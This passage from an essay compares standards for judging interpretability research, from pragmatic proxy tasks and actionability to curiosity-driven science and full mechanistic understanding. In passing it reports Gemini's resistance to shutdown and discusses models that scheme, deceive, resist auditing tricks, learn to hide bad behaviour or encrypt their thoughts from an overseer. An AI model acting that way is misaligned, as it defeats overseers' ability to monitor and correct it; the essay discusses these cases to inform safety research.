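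Google DeepMind partly answers the broader objection by requiring a comparison with simple methods only when a project's contribution is a new method. If the contribution is an insight that matters for safety, a surprising prediction that comes true is enough. Venhoff and Arcuschin, for example, did not need to show that theirs was the best way to compare two models. But Google DeepMind also says that most contributions to safety are about methods, since insights into today's models will rarely apply directly to future ones. Most projects would then still have to compete with simple methods, so the pressure that worries Yogesh would ease but not disappear.

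Simple baselines can also reveal mistaken explanations, as when a comparison with random vectors shows that a steering vector has the wrong label. But researchers may have described an SAE feature correctly even if a prompt changes the model's behaviour more effectively. Reviewers should therefore judge an explanation mainly against rival explanations, and use comparisons with prompting only to test claims of usefulness.

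### Today's tasks and tomorrow's models

Success on a proxy task may not carry over to more advanced models. Google DeepMind tries to reduce this risk by studying behaviour that arises in current leading models. It is more sceptical of toy networks, small models such as GPT-2, and open-ended exploration of models with planted faults, because the quirks of such models may not occur elsewhere.

One reader of the essay argued that models with planted faults are often the better choice, because future models will differ from current ones in ways we can partly predict. For example, auditors can get current models to reveal secrets by choosing the first words of their answers. A more capable model might expect this trick and resist it. Researchers could test this now by teaching a model about the trick, then comparing the trick with methods that examine activations. The results might be the opposite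 of those from ordinary models.

The two sides largely agreed in the exchange that followed. One of the essay's authors accepted that a specially trained model suits tests of one narrow prediction about the future, and the reader accepted that open-ended exploration works better on real models. Another option is to restrict the researchers. They could imitate a system whose answers are too advanced for people to judge by following a rule that they may not read a current model's answers and may only show them to a weaker model.

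Google DeepMind's team would rather wait before working on some problems. Future models might reason in vectors instead of words, which would make it important to detect deception in those vectors. But nobody knows what such models will look like, so a proxy task designed today could easily be the wrong one. The team adds that anyone who expects AGI to be completely unlike current language models should doubt nearly all experimental safety research, not just this approach. That is a fair reply to critics who prefer other experiments, but it gives no reason to think that the methods will transfer to AGI.

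### Actionable interpretability

Orgad and colleagues have a broader aim than Casper or the DeepMind team. They call interpretability research actionable if its insights guide actions that serve some goal outside interpretability. An action here is a decision that a person makes because of the insight and would not have made otherwise. Their argument can be put as follows:

1. Much of the interest in interpretability comes from the expectation that understanding models will help to improve them.
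2. Most of the research has not had such effects, and the field neither measures nor sufficiently rewards them.
3. Applying an insight shows whether it is useful and also provides evidence that it is true of the model.
4. Therefore, actionability should be one of the main criteria for judging interpretability research, though not every paper has to meet it.

They rate research on concreteness, meaning how precisely it specifies an action, and validation, meaning how well the evidence shows that the action works. A 2021 paper by Geva and colleagues, which described MLP layers as a memory of keys and values, is low on both because it recommended no particular action. A 2025 proposal by King and colleagues for verifying scientific models, so that people can trust their predictions, is concrete but untested. ROME, the method for editing single facts, is high on both. There is no example of a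 vague but well-validated action, presumably because an action has to be specified before anyone can test it.

ROME also shows a weakness in the third step of the argument, because its edits worked even though tracing a fact turned out not to show where to edit it. Orgad and colleagues guard against such cases by requiring more than success. For changes to a model's behaviour, they have four criteria:

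- The method should beat standard alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning.
- Changing the parts named in the explanation should have the predicted effects.
- The insight should hold for other training runs, inputs and models.
- The change should affect only its target. If a neuron controls the tone of a review, for example, changing it should leave the facts in the review alone.

An explanation meant for users can be judged by whether it helps them make better decisions, whether they understand it, and whether similar cases get consistent explanations. A doctor might find an explanation useless even if it describes the model correctly. Regulators need to know whether a method makes oversight feasible, for instance by making it less costly to monitor a model than to withdraw it from use.

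These standards are hard to meet, even for researchers who support them. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who said the work was not actionable enough. Orgad and colleagues partly blame incentives, since a new method is often enough to get a paper published, while reviewers may dismiss an application as mere engineering.

They also count better performance as a success, while Casper's top level and the DeepMind team's North Stars concern only safety. Applying the three standards to the same four results shows how much this difference matters. Some of the verdicts below are the researchers' own, and the others follow from their criteria.

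| Result | Casper | Google DeepMind | Orgad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket circuit predicts failures on long lists | Basic science | A valid test, but needs a clearer link to safety | Low concreteness, as it recommends no action |
| Registers improve image models | Useful engineering at most | Outside its goal | Success |
| AlphaZero's concepts help chess players | Useful engineering | Outside its goal | Success |
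| Steering reveals misbehaviour in Sonnet 4.5 | Probably useful engineering | Success | Success |

The steering of Sonnet 4.5 rates well by all three standards, but the ratings of the registers and chess results differ because the standards serve different goals. More evidence about either result would not resolve that difference.

Whether research seems useful can also depend on when someone judges it. Geva and colleagues described MLP layers in 2021 without recommending any action, but a year later their work had helped inspire ROME, a model-editing method. A reviewer who asked for a working application in 2021 would have rejected the paper. The DeepMind team's time limit would have required Geva and colleagues only to confirm a prediction, not to foresee model editing. Orgad and colleagues call such exploratory work imperative for the field.

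## What is understanding worth when it fixes nothing?

Finding out how a transformer adds numbers the way hours add on a clock repaired nothing, and nobody needs a transformer for that task. Two groups of researchers would still call the work a success. One values the explanation as science, much as people value knowing what stars are made of. The other sees small networks as practice for fully understanding networks, which it expects to bring larger practical benefits than quick fixes can.

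These positions are easy to confuse because both are reasons not to judge the field by this year's repairs, but they lead to different choices of problem. Suppose a team has a year either to study how a leading model represents what another person believes or to explain every neuron in a tiny model that writes children's stories. Someone who wants to know what thinking is would choose the first, because even a partial answer would be interesting. Someone who wants full understanding might choose the second, because it tests whether a complete explanation is possible.

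The two groups also count different results as success. If the Alignment Research Center found an algorithm that could show a model was safe by a deduction nobody could follow, the second group would have most of what it wanted and the first group almost nothing. For a similar reason, Olah is somewhat reluctant to hand interpretability over to AI systems. He compares the result to the computer proof of the four colour theorem (that four colours are enough for any map), which no person can understand and many mathematicians find unattractive. On a practical level, he also worries that anyone who uses one AI to check another has to trust the checker.

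### Spectacles and telescopes

Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, answered Google DeepMind's call for pragmatic interpretability with a story about Venetian glass. In 1600 the glassmakers of Murano sold spectacles, which roughly doubled the working life of people who needed them. Bau compares pragmatic interpretability to this trade, and he means it as praise. In 1608 the Dutch spectacle-maker Hans Lipperhey applied for a patent on a spyglass. Galileo heard of it the next year, built his own, and increased the magnification from three times to twenty. He showed the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles away, and the senators doubled his salary.

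Then Galileo pointed the telescope at the sky instead of at ships. He saw craters on the Moon and moons around Jupiter, which Bau describes as the first direct evidence for Copernicus's view that the Earth is a planet orbiting the Sun. Bau thinks AI has created a similar opportunity. For thousands of years humans were the only clear example of rational thought, and now there is a second one that researchers can take apart and measure. Questions such as what a belief is could become scientific, and Bau would pursue them even without a practical reason.

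Bau describes three aims for his lab: science, detecting deception, and helping people go on learning and thinking in a world full of capable AI. He considers detecting deception the most pragmatic aim but gives most weight to the third.

A reader of the essay objected that Galileo was not idly curious, since he had long worked on the great questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and revised the text, adding that some questions are more important than others. This brings him closer to Google DeepMind, which also tells curious researchers to start somewhere likely to matter. They still differ over what matters, because Bau does not require questions about the nature of thought to bear on safety.

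The story also partly supports the pragmatists. Galileo could look at Jupiter because craftsmen had spent years learning to make good lenses for customers with poor eyesight.

### Newton, Darwin and the people nobody remembers

One reader of Google DeepMind's essay argued more generally that researchers who choose projects by their expected impact will miss the most important discoveries, because almost nobody can say in advance what such a discovery will be good for. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world. This would have been even harder before they had their theories, and harder again if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years.

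This is plausible about Newton and Darwin, but we remember them because they succeeded. To compare curiosity with planning, we would also need to count the curious people who found nothing. Suppose eight of ten great discoveries came from curiosity and two from planned research. If there were 8,000 curiosity-driven projects and 200 planned ones, a planned project was ten times as likely to succeed. These numbers are invented, and curiosity might in fact have the higher success rate, but we can't find out from a list of famous successes.

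Another participant pointed out that curiosity can do harm, since it drove much of the progress in AI that safety researchers now worry about. The first reader replied that early AI researchers were trying to understand thought, and that the field later set this aside to improve scores on measurable tasks. The reader admitted that such an explanation is easy to construct after the fact.

The same reader defends science for more than its own sake, hoping that principled research could show in advance whether a way of making AI safe will work, whereas engineering without such understanding depends partly on luck. By this standard, the reader considers only two areas of AI safety robustly good, including mechanistic interpretability. Nate Soares, who fears that insights into models will speed up AI development, would dispute that. A third participant thinks the vast majority of progress comes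 from engineering, defined broadly enough to include a lot of academic science.

### A biology and a physics of networks

Olah wrote in 2023 that safety was his goal, but that the structures inside networks are beautiful enough to make the research worthwhile even if safety were less urgent. He also argued that a young field learns more when researchers follow their own tastes than when they reason backwards from safety goals. Google DeepMind recommended nearly the opposite two years later.

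He hopes to find structures much larger than circuits, perhaps something like a heart or a respiratory system. Circuits would then be the foundation for checking claims about those structures, just as mathematicians can reduce a proof to axioms but seldom work that way. This foundation is necessary because misleading evidence for a plausible idea is easy to find. For example, a probe for dog heads may succeed one layer before the model detects them, because the model has already detected snouts, fur and eyes, which together predict a dog's head very well.

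Olah thinks it is a good sign if a theory of small parts predicts where a large-scale law will fail. The ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, breaks down when the gas turns into a liquid, and a theory of molecules should predict when that happens. Language models also follow large-scale laws, and their prediction errors fall quite smoothly as developers use more computing power. Olah thinks the formation of induction heads probably explains a bump in one of these error curves. The explanation doesn't repair any model, but it connects a few attention heads with the behaviour of a whole network.

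Simon and colleagues want a theory at the larger scale, which they call learning mechanics. They describe it as the physics of deep learning, and mechanistic interpretability as the biology. The theory would explain how training changes a network's weights and what the network ends up representing. They are optimistic because researchers know the architecture, the data and the rule for updating the weights, and can measure everything that happens during training. The problem is hard because these components interact in complicated ways.

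Such a theory of training should explain, among other facts, the mechanisms that reverse engineers discover. For instance, it should explain why every copy of the clock network learned the same method, and what determines the frequencies each copy uses.

Simon and colleagues give scientific, practical and safety reasons for this programme. The scientific reason rests on historical cases that, unlike Bau's, began with practical work and led to a theory that later helped engineers. Engineers built steam engines before anyone had a theory of heat, and the theory that followed explained far more than engines. Aeroplanes, developed partly by trial and error, helped motivate a theory of airflow that improved aircraft and explained how birds fly.

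Even a successful theory of this kind might not give Olah what he wants for safety. It would mostly predict averages, while a claim such as "this model will never lie" is about the worst case. A theory could predict a model's average error very precisely and still miss a rare case where the model deceives its user.

Potts encourages researchers to be as ambitious as biologists, who have not been discouraged by the complexity of living things. He thinks neural networks should be much easier to understand, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. The comparison supports the scientific position better than it supports the hope for full understanding, since biologists have learned an enormous amount without fully understanding any animal.

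### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Some interpretability research teaches people something without changing the model. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023) studied AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself without human instruction. They argue that most interpretability research looks in models only for knowledge that people already have. They wanted to find knowledge in AlphaZero that people lacked, then teach it to them.

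They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, which means that it must help with some task and contain nothing irrelevant. Their method has four steps:

1. Find a vector in AlphaZero's activations for each concept. The concepts they were most interested in motivate a plan over several moves, so the method uses both AlphaZero's network and its search through possible continuations.
2. Keep only vectors that contain something present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games.
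3. Test whether another AI program, with no knowledge of the concept, can learn it and use it to do better at a task.
4. Turn the surviving concepts into chess puzzles, each with a position and AlphaZero's solution.

Many vectors may fit a concept in the first step, so Schut and colleagues choose the one whose entries have the smallest sum, ignoring minus signs. Suppose a position with the concept has the activation (3, 1), one without it has (1, 0), and the vector must give the first a reading at least 1 higher than the second. The vectors (0.5, 0) and (0, 1) both do this, but the researchers would choose (0.5, 0) because its total is 0.5 instead of 1. This rule leads to vectors with few nonzero entries, and the researchers use it to try to leave out irrelevant information. The method assumes that each concept corresponds to a single direction, so it may miss concepts that don't.

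Four of the world's best grandmasters then tried puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried again. All four got better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose. In one puzzle, most players would capture with a rook to continue playing on the kingside, the half of the board where kings usually shelter. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to the back row so that its pieces can regroup on the other side, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage.

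The concepts often combined familiar chess ideas in ways that break traditional principles. Schut and colleagues suspect that people learn early to associate certain ideas with certain kinds of position, and that AlphaZero never acquired those habits.

One of Doshi-Velez and Kim's tests of an explanation is whether it helps people predict what a model will do, and by that test the grandmasters understood AlphaZero better after the lesson. But nobody had recovered its algorithm. The players learned from examples and had to work out for themselves what the examples had in common, so the study relied on their exceptional skill. Results from four such players can show that this teaching is possible, but not that ordinary players would benefit. Agreement with AlphaZero is also a less direct measure of improvement at chess than winning games.

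In chess, researchers can check whether a move is good. Schut and colleagues hope that doctors might one day learn the reasoning behind an AI system's diagnoses, but telling a new medical insight from a mistake would be much harder. Bau considers the chess study very important because it makes people more knowledgeable, the aim he ranks highest. The study would have no value under a standard that counts only changes to models.

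### A debugger for neural networks

Leo Gao's argument in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* is practical from beginning to end. It can be put in five steps:

1. Several explanations often fit a model's outward behaviour equally well, especially if the model may be scheming (pretending to share its developers' goals).
2. A mechanistic account can tell these explanations apart and expose false assumptions that nobody had thought to question.
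3. The most powerful future systems will probably look very different from today's models, so the most valuable knowledge is the kind that will still apply to them.
4. The better researchers understand why a safety method works, the more likely it is to keep working, or at least to give some warning before it fails.
5. Therefore, full understanding is worth a large bet, even though it may turn out to be impossible.

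The second step relies on a comparison with ordinary programming. A programmer looking for a bug can add lines that print a few chosen values, then run the program again. If a shop's software charges too much, she might print the total, then the tax, then the discount, and learn a little each time. A debugger pauses the program and displays all its variables, so she may notice at once that the software has counted one item twice, something she hadn't thought to check.

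Gao's comparison to a debugger leaves out the hardest part, which is finding the right units to inspect. Researchers can already pause a network at any layer and read every activation. But a debugger helps because the programmer gave the variables names such as "total" and "discount", and nobody has named a network's variables. Researchers still disagree about what the right units are.

Guo's edits to the lookup step withstood retraining better than edits guided by causal tracing, which gives some support to the fourth step, at least within a single model. There is less support across models. The clearer orders ended Gemini's resistance to shutdown but did not always work on OpenAI's models. This shows that a correct reason for one model's behaviour may not apply to another's, but it is only a weak test of Gao's claim, because Google DeepMind's explanation of the resistance was not mechanistic.

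The value of understanding a model depends largely on what Olah calls universality, the tendency of different networks to learn the same features and circuits. In the best case, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and use it for every new model. In the worst case, they would have to study a few important models separately and hope that developers stopped replacing them every year. Olah expects at least some universality, and many features recur across image models.

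Gao's research plan depends on this too. He hopes researchers would learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2 from a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model. One commenter would fully explain single-layer models before moving on to models with two and four layers. Google DeepMind's doubts about small models apply to both plans. Unlike Olah, Gao also wants constant measurement. He values open-ended exploration for its breakthroughs, but thinks a field needs regular feedback from experiments to stay healthy.

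### Can a weaker goal still be called ambitious?

The first commenter under *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* points out that Gao promises full understanding but mostly defends better debugging, and that a plan designed for debugging would look quite different. The criticism is fair, because finding one fault quickly doesn't require explaining every neuron. The commenter also doubts that a goal weaker than full understanding would differ from pragmatic work.

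The commenter and Gao disagree little in practice. The commenter likes most of the research Gao recommends, expects it to give people new ways to examine and control models, and thinks many of its methods are more likely than others to work on very different future systems. The commenter mainly objects to promoting a goal that is probably impossible.

One way to distinguish the two kinds of work is by how much of a model they try to explain. A pragmatic researcher can choose the part that matters for a task and ignore the rest. An ambitious researcher could be held to a standard proposed by another participant in these debates, which requires dividing a model into parts so that, for almost any part picked at random, someone can explain about 90% of what training put into it. Gao's work on sparse models clearly aims at this standard but falls short of it, because the models remain hard to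 interpret outside the chosen circuits.

Another commenter argued for this coverage on practical grounds, because pragmatic methods are limited if acting on a signal of bad behaviour teaches the model to hide it. With full understanding, researchers might achieve more, since they could see what had gone wrong and correct the cause. A further reply described an extreme case in which an AI encrypts its thoughts and an overseer can read none of them.

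A complete explanation of the weights might help even if a model encrypts its thoughts, because the model must be able to use those thoughts, so whatever decodes them must be somewhere in the network. An explanation of half the network might miss the decoder. The possibility that models hide their thoughts is therefore a much stronger argument for nearly complete explanations than for the partial ones researchers have now.

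### Is there too much curiosity?

Google DeepMind's team accepts much of the case for curiosity. It says that undirected science may well produce the most important insights and that some of the field should pursue it, though team members disagree about how much. But the team expects researchers to do more of this work than its value justifies, because many find it the most appealing. It also argues that persisting with a great idea is easier than recognising which ideas are great.

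We can't tell whether too many interpretability researchers are driven by curiosity without knowing how many people work on what, and why. The field has grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, but published estimates sort them only into loose categories. One interpretability researcher describes a bubble in which people drift towards esoteric problems that few people outside it care about, but adds that such work may still be valuable. This is one person's impression, and researchers can also work on esoteric problems in the hope of a practical result.

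We would also need to know what the work achieves. A fair study would list projects when they begin, record what each is meant to accomplish, and follow all of them for years, including those that researchers abandon. The citation study by Mosbach's team can't settle this, because it starts from published papers.

Even a careful study might not settle the matter if the benefits come from rare breakthroughs. Suppose one curiosity-driven project in 500 leads to a breakthrough that justifies all the others. The chance of seeing none in 300 independent projects is 0.998^300, or about 55%. A long run without a breakthrough would then be weak evidence against curiosity-driven research. But we'd expect the same run if such research never produced breakthroughs, so the possibility of one can't justify unlimited spending.

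Gao's claim about lasting fixes would be easier to test. Researchers could collect repairs that work equally well today, some with a well-tested mechanistic explanation and some found by trial and error, and apply them to the next few generations of models. If the explained repairs kept working no more often than the others, his main practical argument would be much weaker. Developers release new models often enough that the test could take less than a decade.

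The best division of effort also depends on how soon very powerful AI arrives. Someone who expects it within three years has reason to prefer methods that already work. The commenter who defended full understanding would call a line of research promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Another commenter was glad that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were trying different approaches, as long as both kept publishing, though Gao replied that he was speaking only for himself.

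AI would probably help one kind of curiosity more than the other. An agent could try thousands of ways to simplify circuits, using a test to check that they still match the model. There is no such test yet for Bau's question of what a belief is, so people may have to do more of that work themselves.
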